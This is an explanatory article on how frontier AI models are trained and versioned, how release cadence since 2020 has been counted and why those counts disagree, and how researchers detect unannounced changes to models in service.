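# Release cadence of frontier AI models and the speed of post-training

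## How a model version is made and what a release interval measures

The release cadence of frontier AI models is the number of new versions that developers release in a given period. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. The best-known ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each is built around a large language model, a system that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Around 2020, a developer released a flagship model every few years. In 2026, the leading developers release one every few weeks or months, and they also change models already in service, sometimes without changing the name.

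Observers explain the faster cadence in two main ways. Some attribute it to an improvement loop, in which a developer's current models write code and run experiments for the next ones, so each generation arrives sooner. Others attribute it mainly to commercial pressure, because companies competing for customers and investors gain from having the newest model on the market and can do so by releasing smaller improvements more often. Readers need to know how developers make a version to judge between these explanations, because a "new model" can be the result of anything from three weeks of further training of an existing model to months of training from scratch.

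### From data to deployment

Work on a model version starts with text. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model, describes a corpus of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. Developers also clean their data. For example, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes filters that reduce personal information and classifiers that help keep out harmful material.

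In pretraining, the first training stage and for years the largest, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in this text. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more likely. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its losses on them are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, here about 2.8, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

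The model that comes out of pretraining is called the base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. A base model has broad knowledge, but it is awkward to use because, as Microsoft AI points out, pretraining does not specify how it should behave.

Post-training covers all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to respond to requests by training on instructions with example answers. Preference tuning may come next, using pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the stage after that, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is the setting for a task, including its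 tools and automatic scoring, and a rollout is one complete attempt. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does this. Cursor gives its model a coding problem inside a copy of a real codebase, generates a group of rollouts with different solutions, and updates the weights according to the quality of each.

Post-training used to take far less computation than pretraining. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that an early recipe took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for RL, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. In that estimate, pretraining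 falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The first comparison covers one model's training, while the second covers two companies' whole workload and includes projections for the later quarters. Even so, the change is far too large for those differences to explain.

Post-training recipes have also changed. Lambert describes a three-step recipe in 2022 and, by 2026, a practice of training several specialist models and merging them into one. Microsoft AI did this with separate specialists for scientific reasoning, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. Specialists can be trained in parallel, so the calendar time of post-training need not grow in proportion to the amount of training.

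Evaluation, including safety testing, runs alongside training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes every stage of its work. The institute tested checkpoints, the saved states of the weights, at each transition between stages to decide which to carry forward. Microsoft AI had testers try to provoke harmful behaviour throughout development so that it could fix weaknesses before release. A developer also has to decide before launch which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifies the models as high-risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

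Deployment can involve more changes to the model. The last stage NVIDIA lists for one Nemotron model is quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs faster and more cheaply.

After training a new base model, a developer must repeat all the later stages. Fine-tuning and RL start over because the weights are new, and the best settings may have changed. Ettinger and colleagues had to run each post-training stage several times to find settings that suited their base model. The developer can still reuse its data sets, RL environments and test suites. With an old base model, the developer can begin at fine-tuning or resume RL from a checkpoint, then repeat the evaluation, safety testing and deployment. The Olmo team did both. Its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training, about 47 of them on the base model. The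 team then continued its best RL run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

### What can change behind a version name

No common rule ties a version number to a stage of training. OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss shows this clearly, because that loss does not depend on RL (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved markedly from GPT-5.3 on. The step from 4 to 5 looked like a new generation but brought little visible change in pretraining, while the step from 5.2 to 5.3 brought a good deal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen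 about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. However, an equal loss does not prove that two versions share a base, and OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of held-out text.

Some versions start from an existing base model that the developer pretrains further. For Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a base model from another company, and continued its pretraining on a mix of mostly code before starting RL. To test whether this helped, Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning recipe and an identical RL run. The checkpoints with lower loss earned higher RL scores. Three checkpoints of one small model are weak evidence, but the result suggests why developers return to pretraining even when post-training takes most of the compute.

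A new name may also belong to a smaller model in the same family. Developers often make these by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's range as base models plus some number of rounds of reasoning training and distillation, with "mini" as the usual label for the small models. OpenAI doesn't always use that label. GPT-5.6 covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the last two are cheaper.

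A silent update changes a model or its serving system without a new name or a clear announcement. Cursor uses an extreme form of this practice, though its updates are not fully silent because it has described the process publicly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, runs its test suites to catch regressions, and deploys the new checkpoint. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between user groups, the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

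A product can change even when its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents GPT-5 as a "unified system" that sometimes answers quickly and sometimes thinks for longer. Changing how it selects between the two would alter the answers people get without any training, as would running the model at lower numerical precision.

Outsiders have to infer how a new version was made. AI Futures uses the models' knowledge cutoffs and prices as clues. Two models with different cutoffs are very unlikely to share a base, and similar prices suggest similar sizes. Neither clue would show whether a model had an extra month of RL.

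### Release interval and cycle time

A release interval is the number of days between two successive releases under a stated counting rule. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, at the request of the US government. It published the full system card on 9 July. Depending on the counting rule, the release date can be 26 June or 9 July, a difference of 13 days, and GPT-5.6 can count as one release or three.

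Cycle time is the time from starting work on a version to releasing it. It can be much longer than the release interval because versions overlap. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a version and starts a new one every two months. Version A starts on 1 January and is released on 1 July. B runs from March to September, C from May to November, and D from 1 July to the following January. Once A is out, the developer releases six versions a year and always has three under way (the six-month cycle time divided by the two-month release interval).

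Suppose that on 1 July, with A in users' hands, the developer learns something that calls for a change in pretraining. B and C have already passed that stage, so D is the first version that can include the change, which reaches users in January, six months later. A competitor that completes each version in two months would have the same release dates but could get such a change to users in two months. If each full pass through the loop made development 10% more productive, the first developer would gain 21% from its two passes in a year, and the competitor would gain 77% from its six.

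In practice, some lessons reach users sooner than others. If post-training, testing and deployment fill the last two months of the cycle, a better RL environment can still go into B and reach users in September. Some gains need no training at all. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives better prompting and better tool use as examples. A good coding assistant also speeds up work on every version under way as soon as it is released. A developer therefore has several cycle times, one for each kind of lesson, and the longest is for pretraining.

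In March 2025 Forethought put a frontier training run at about three months and the gap between frontier releases at one to two years, which leaves most of the gap to research and preparation. It models progress as software improvement followed by retraining, but notes that the two overlap in practice. OpenAI's 2026 models may be an example of a long development cycle with short intervals between releases. In a LessWrong comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) recalls that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI released GPT-5 and several successors during those two years. gw offers the long-cycle explanation tentatively, as a hypothesis to beat.

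Cursor's five-hour updates are the reverse case. They come very quickly and produce no named releases, but each one adjusts only the last stage of training.

### What the two explanations predict

Both explanations account for more releases per year, so a count of releases cannot decide between them. They part ways on other quantities.

| Quantity | Tighter improvement loops | Commercial pressure |
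|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | Shorter | Unchanged, with more versions under way or less work in each |
| Capability growth per year | Faster | No faster |
| Capability gain per release | Can hold steady as releases come closer together | Smaller |
| Largest speed-up | At developers that use their own models most | At developers with the closest rivals |
| Release dates | When the work is ready | Clustered around rivals' launches |

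Capability growth is the most informative of these, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise treats an upward bend in benchmark results as the clearest sign of a real acceleration. But it can mislead in both directions. Commercial success pays for more chips and researchers, which can speed up progress without a loop, and so can a new method. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the capability trends of OpenAI and Anthropic each became about twice as steep, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people credit the later change to AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the arrival of large-scale RL, as at OpenAI about a year earlier. A one-off gain would steepen the trend once, whereas a loop should keep steepening it, and a few months of data may not be enough to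 tell the two apart.

The other rows also have weaknesses. Only the developers know their cycle times. Release dates could cluster because rivals receive the same generation of chips in the same season. The developers that use their own models most may also have the most money.

More than one explanation can be true at once. In the worked example, three lines of work with a six-month cycle gave six releases a year. If the developer's own models help cut the cycle to four months, and competition leads it to run six lines instead of three, it will release 18 versions a year, three times as many. The shorter cycle contributes a factor of 1.5 and the extra lines a factor of 2, but someone who had only the release dates could not work out that split.

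## Release dates since 2020: counts and intervals

Release dates alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but every developer publishes them and many people have counted them, with different results. Published averages for 2023 range from one new model every 17 days to one every 73. For 2026, one count shows a steep speed-up and another shows none. Most of the disagreement comes from which developers and models each count includes.

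### Main releases from five developers

The table below lists main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A version counts if the developer announced it under a new name or number, opened it to outside users (by public launch or open application), and presented it as the strongest or largest general-purpose model it offered at the time. The table excludes cheaper versions such as Claude Haiku, versions for one field (GPT-5.3-Codex, for programming), versions that only use more computing power on each answer (GPT-5 Pro), and upgrades that kept an old name, such as the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each date is the first day outside users had access, including access to a preview.

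| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–22 | GPT-3 (11 Jun 2020); GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT (30 Nov 2022) | | | | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar); GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude (14 Mar); Claude 2 (11 Jul); Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | PaLM 2 (10 May); Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) | LLaMA (24 Feb); Llama 2 (18 Jul) | DeepSeek LLM (29 Nov) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May); o1 (12 Sep) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar); Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (8 Feb); 1.5 Pro (15 Feb); 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) | Llama 3 (18 Apr); Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | V2 (7 May); V2.5 (5 Sep); V3 (26 Dec) |
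| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb); o3 (16 Apr); GPT-5 (7 Aug); GPT-5.1 (13 Nov); GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb); Opus 4 (22 May); Opus 4.1 (5 Aug); Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep); Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb); 2.5 Pro (25 Mar); 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | R1 (20 Jan); V3.1 (21 Aug); V3.2 (29 Sep) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar); GPT-5.5 (23 Apr); GPT-5.6 (9 Jul); GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb); Opus 4.7 (16 Apr); Opus 4.8 (28 May); Fable 5 (9 Jun); Fable 5.1 (1 Sep); Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb); Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) | Muse Spark (8 Apr); Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul); Muse Spark 1.3 (by 3 Sep) | V4 Pro (24 Apr) |

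Dates for recent models come mainly from the developers' own logs: Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), and Google's Gemini changelog (2026). Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the autumn entries of Google's changelog. Most of the Meta and DeepSeek dates come from a table of model scores by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Launch announcements supply the older dates. The entries run to 5 November 2026 for OpenAI, 12 November for Anthropic, 3 December for Google, early September for Meta and the start of August for DeepSeek.

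OpenAI opened its GPT-3 service to applicants on 11 June 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 1,006 days (33 months) later. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a newsletter essay with one of the more careful counts, puts the gap at 29 months. That is the time from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, so the essay may have used the wrong end date. Both figures are much longer than OpenAI's later intervals in the table, which average 156 days for those that ended in 2024, 91 for 2025 and 67 for 2026.

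A few releases are borderline, and whether they are counted changes the intervals considerably. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 as its most intelligent model for sustained agentic and coding work, although Flash is its cheaper line and Epoch AI scores the model slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.4 against 154.6). The table leaves it out, so Google appears to go 264 days without a main release. If it were included, the longest wait in 2026 would be 175 days. Including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, another borderline case, would split an 84-day interval into intervals of 56 and 28 days.

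The choice of which day counts as the release can matter just as much. OpenAI made GPT-5.3-Codex available on 5 February 2026 but did not add it to its developer interface until 24 February, so GPT-5.4 came 28 days after the first date and 9 days after the second. A second Epoch AI table gives two dates for o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and released 117 days later. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with wider access "in the coming days". OpenAI had slowed that release to add safety tests after it judged that the model's hacking ability could reach the company's "critical" threshold. An interval that ends with Astra therefore includes some waiting for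 tests as well as development time.

### What the published counts include

Segreto counts flagship text and reasoning models from the five developers in the table plus xAI and Moonshot AI. Models that one developer launches on the same day count as one release. The total is 67 releases between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that an AI search service generated from public trackers, is much broader. It covers 223 public language models released by ten developers since 2018, including small versions. Of these, 21 came out in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. OpenAI alone accounts for 63 of the 223, nearly as many as Segreto finds at all seven of his companies.

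A chart that circulated on X in September 2026 covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, the chart shows one major model every 73 days in 2023 and one every 18 days in 2026.

The venture investor Tunguz (2026) counts every model from a major developer in the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, from November 2025 onwards. He finds a steady rate of about 20 a month.

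| Count | What it covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart in 新智元 | Major models, two developers | 73 | – | – | 18 |
| Segreto | Flagships, seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to mid-July) |
| Release table above | Strongest or largest model, five developers | 37 | 31 | 21 | 18 (to 3 September) |
| Keenable | All tracked language models, ten developers | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July) |
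| Tunguz | All major-developer models in one catalogue | – | – | – | about 1.5, flat |

*Average days between releases. The release-table row, Keenable's 2026 figure and Tunguz's figure are the length of the period divided by the number of releases.*

Segreto's count and the release table nearly match for 2023 and 2024 but diverge after that. By 2026, Segreto counts a flagship every 8 days, while the table has one every 18 days. Segreto's count includes two more developers, which explains some of the difference. The rest comes from models that their developers sell as flagships, or that Segreto counts as flagships, when the same company already has a stronger model on the market. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as coming close to Fable 5 at half the price.

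The widest counts also suggest that the flow of new models barely grew in 2026. Keenable counted 55 releases in seven months, a rate of about 94 a year and only 12% more than in 2025, and Tunguz sees no upward trend. Yet Segreto's average gap between releases nearly halved. Both results can be right if developers kept up roughly the same output but presented a larger share of it as flagships. Segreto partly accepts this, attributing part of the last halving to a one-time change in which developers began to ship point releases instead of saving everything for an annual flagship.

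Tunguz's second figure is consistent with this. He also counts large steps, when a new model raises the best score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by at least three points. The median gap between large steps is about 3.5 months, with smaller steps in between. The section "Capability and loss trends" covers how much capability each release adds.

### The pooling effect

The average gap between model releases across the industry can shrink even if no company changes its pace. Suppose five developers each release a model every 91 days, or four times a year. Together they release 20 models a year, one every 18 days. If five more developers join at the same pace, this gap falls to 9 days, though each company still takes 91. The industry-wide gap in days is 365 divided by the total number of releases per year, so it shrinks whenever another developer joins.

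In the Chinese article, the interval between releases shortens as more developers are counted, though the article does not present this as an effect of the counting. Between 1 January and 22 September 2026 (265 days), it counts 14 flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic, or one every 19 days. It then adds at least 28 from ten Chinese developers, or about one every 9 days, and uses the combined figure of one every six days as its headline. The article also quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicting a new model every day by early 2027.

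Segreto acknowledges the problem, calling the industry-level figure "largely a composition effect". When he extrapolates each company's trend separately, Anthropic would reach daily releases around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033, while Google would never reach them on its 2026 trend.

Pooling explains why the industry figure is 8 days when no single company gets below about a month. It explains much less of the fall from 29 days in 2024 to 8 in 2026, a 3.6-fold increase in pace, because the two leading companies sped up by about as much. In Segreto's own figures, Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, a four-fold increase in pace, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35, a three-fold increase.

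Under the narrower rule used for the release table, both companies speed up less, and Anthropic speeds up later. Anthropic's average interval between releases is 106 days for 2024, 104 for 2025 and 58 for 2026.

### One product line: Claude Opus

Data for a single company can also pool several product lines, so it helps to follow one line. Opus is Anthropic's large model and was its top line until the company released Fable in June 2026.

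| Version | Release date | Days since the previous Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

The intervals do not shorten steadily. The five that ended in 2026 averaged 60 days, against 93 for the two before, but the longest interval was the second and the shortest was the fifth. By late May 2026 the intervals had fallen from 111 days to 73, 70 and then 42, which might have suggested a monthly Opus by the autumn, but the next two were longer than 42 days. With only seven intervals, a single delayed launch can create or erase an apparent trend.

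新智元 reports that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. It illustrates the change with Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, but those releases were 57 and 60 days apart. Anthropic's pace rose because it was releasing more model lines. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That is an average of one launch every 22 days, although no line got a new version in less than 57 days. Sonnet 5 came 133 days after Sonnet 4.6, and Haiku 5.5 came 357 days after Haiku 4.5.

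The intervals between Google's Flash models, by contrast, shortened and then lengthened, a change that a yearly average would hide. Gemini 3.6 Flash came 63 days after 3.5 Flash, 3.7 came 23 days after 3.6, and 3.8 came 20 days after 3.7. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the model to which Google directs Flash users, followed 71 days later. Google released Hydrogen, the larger Carbon and a third model, Neon, within nine days in November.

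### Gaps between benchmark leaders

Counting only models that take first place on a benchmark index also avoids arguments over what counts as a flagship. Keenable does this with an index from the site temperature2, on which 27 models have held the outright lead. The average of the last five gaps between new leaders was 147.2 days at the end of 2024, 15.8 at the end of 2025 and 28.2 in July 2026.

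The fall looks dramatic partly because the averages cover different lengths of time. Five gaps of 147.2 days add up to 736 days, so the first average starts at about the launch of ChatGPT and includes all of 2023, when few models challenged GPT-4. Five gaps of 15.8 days add up to 79 days, a single busy autumn. The average has since risen to 28.2 days, which covers nearly five months and is probably a better measure of the current pace.

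The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, can be used as a check. Epoch AI's table marks the models that took the lead. The same five-gap average, calculated from their release dates, was 58 days at the end of 2024, 48 at the end of 2025 and 41 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took first place. New leaders therefore appear more often on this index too, but the interval shrinks gradually, with no collapse in 2025 and no rebound afterwards. GPT-4's long time in the lead does not inflate the 2024 figure, because five more models took the lead after Claude 3 Opus did in early 2024 and before the year ended.

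Neither series is very robust. GPT-5 Pro took the ECI lead from GPT-5 by only 0.29 points, and Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its score runs from 148.9 to 152.5. A small change in the mix of benchmarks could add or remove a leader, which would shift an average of only five gaps considerably.

Leader counts also miss releases that matter. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reports, citing Artificial Analysis, that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's biggest launch of 2026, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol from two months earlier and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A strict leader count on that index would leave out Astra, although it scored two points higher than Sol on Artificial Analysis' coding index at about the same cost.

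### Mollick's claim that only two developers are speeding up

On 19 June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes widely about AI, argued that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, developers with that capability should release models and products faster and faster. He added that this appeared to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other companies, including those that had seemed to be catching up a year before.

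SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) appeared the next day and checked the claim against release data. It counts distinct, publicly available frontier or flagship models and major version bumps since early 2023, and excludes point releases to avoid rewarding companies for inflating their version numbers. Because a running total always rises, SwiftAlerts also gives the number of releases in the latest four quarters, which rises only if the pace increases. On that measure, Anthropic roughly tripled its rate over the period and OpenAI more than doubled its rate. Google's rate stayed flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026. SwiftAlerts describes Meta as in decline and DeepSeek as steady.

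The table sets its figures beside the average intervals from the release table.

| Developer | SwiftAlerts: total releases, 2023 to mid-2026 | SwiftAlerts: releases in the latest four quarters | Average interval, 2024 (days) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 106 | 104 | 58 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 156 | 91 | 67 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 124 | 114 | 179 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 186 | 256 | 172 |
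| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 131 | 92 | 207 |

Both sets of figures agree with Mollick about the two companies he names. His claim about the others is weaker.

Meta's count of zero is wrong. SwiftAlerts, and Segreto a month later, report that Meta has released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI dates Muse Spark to 8 April 2026. Muse Spark was 6 ECI points behind the best model at the time of its release, compared with nearly 12 for Llama 4. Meta then released version 1.1 after 92 days and version 1.3 within another 56 days. Its average interval for 2026 is high only because it includes the year-long wait before Muse Spark.

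Counting Gemini 3.5 Flash, the borderline case above, lowers Google's average interval for 2026 from 179 days to 119, about the same as in 2025. Google's pace would then be flat, as Mollick said, rather than slowing. DeepSeek's 207 days is a single interval. SwiftAlerts calls DeepSeek's pace quarterly but reports only two releases in a year.

All of these counts are small. In the latest four quarters, Anthropic had six releases and Google had four. A company that released models at random times, averaging four a year, would have six or more in about one year out of five. Developers space their releases more evenly than that, so the difference means somewhat more than this calculation suggests, but moving one or two releases across the cutoff would erase it.

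SwiftAlerts acknowledges that reasonable people would define "major" releases differently, which would change its counts slightly. It also treats cadence as a proxy, since a steeper curve is consistent with models helping to build their successors but equally consistent with more money, better management or a decision to ship more often. Where SwiftAlerts argues for a feedback loop, it places the loop in the organisation, whose engineers use each model to build the next, because the deployed model stays frozen between versions.

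Google made one such decision in July 2026, when it said it would start releasing new models and updates almost monthly, according to the analyst firm Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. The firm reads this as an answer to OpenAI and Anthropic. The 23-day and 20-day gaps between Flash models followed within weeks.

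## Tests of models in service: updates without a new name

Counts of named releases leave out every change a developer makes to a model without renaming it. Unless the developer discloses such a change, as Cursor does with its five-hour checkpoints, an outsider has to infer it from the model's answers. The basic method is to send the same prompts at regular intervals and check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers even if the model has not changed.

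### The 2023 study of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early test of this kind, and it was widely discussed and often misread. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions of each model to developers as dated snapshots, so the researchers could run the same questions on each.

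The study's best-known test was to identify whether a given number, such as 17077, is prime. The original version had 500 such questions, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 got 97.6% of them right in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers tested were prime, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Most answers listed the divisors to check but skipped the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded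 that the models' behaviour had changed, which regular fine-tuning would explain, but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 99.7% of the numbers composite, so it scored about what it would have by always answering "composite". The March score of 84.0% seems to conflict with the finding that this version also guessed, but the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composite numbers are divisible by 2 or 5. Their March transcripts show GPT-4 recognizing exactly those numbers as composite, but missing that 4323 is divisible by 3. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every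 number with a factor below 30, so checking for divisibility by 2 or 5 could not help on their test.

Some of the decline was still real for users. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4. Its accuracy at counting "happy" numbers (a property that depends on the squares of a number's digits) fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, which the all-primes flaw does not explain. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in a model's behavior can break a product as thoroughly as a loss of capability. But because the study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled, it is evidence of how much fine-tuning can change in three months, not of how often OpenAI made changes without a label.

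### Comparing whole sets of answers

Repeating a benchmark is an expensive way to monitor a model for changes. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day. Accuracy scores also miss changes that don't affect the number of right answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) detects changes by comparing the text of answers. The tester collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service today and one from a reference, which can be the original weights or the same service at an earlier date. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the method counts the positions at which both have the same token. If a single model produced both sets, pairs across the sets will match about as often as pairs within them. For example, if pairs within each set match at 12 positions out of 50 on average and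 pairs across the sets at only 9, the distance between the sets is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The tester then works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts, about ten answers to each, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the median case, it caught the alteration 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at detecting when a model ran at 16-bit precision, a common way to save memory. It could detect fine-tuning on computer code even with prompts from Wikipedia, because full fine-tuning changes a model's answers well beyond the subject of the training data. A tester can therefore use arbitrary prompts without guessing what a developer has changed.

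The team then tested 31 services that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. This result shows differences between hosts at one time, so it doesn't give a rate of change. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), researchers used the test on three resellers of access to well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's. The researchers warn that a match on the sampled prompts does not prove that a reseller is serving the real model.

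### A test based on word probabilities

A more sensitive test uses the probabilities that a model computes before it picks a token. Some application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to a model, return the natural logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these values that needs only one token of output:

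1. Send the prompt "x", and ask for one token and the log probabilities of the leading candidates (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Collect several responses from an earlier period and the same number from a later one.
3. Average each candidate's log probability within each period. If a candidate is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response, because the true value cannot be higher.
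4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each candidate, and average those differences. Call the result S.
5. Pool all the responses, shuffle them into two random groups and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose three candidates have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the earlier period and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in the later one. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.012, and a tester using the usual 5% threshold would conclude that something had changed.

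To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small models. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked an altered copy above an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their new test scored 0.915, and the older model equality testing scored 0.670. Hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with the new test and $146 with model equality testing. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little.

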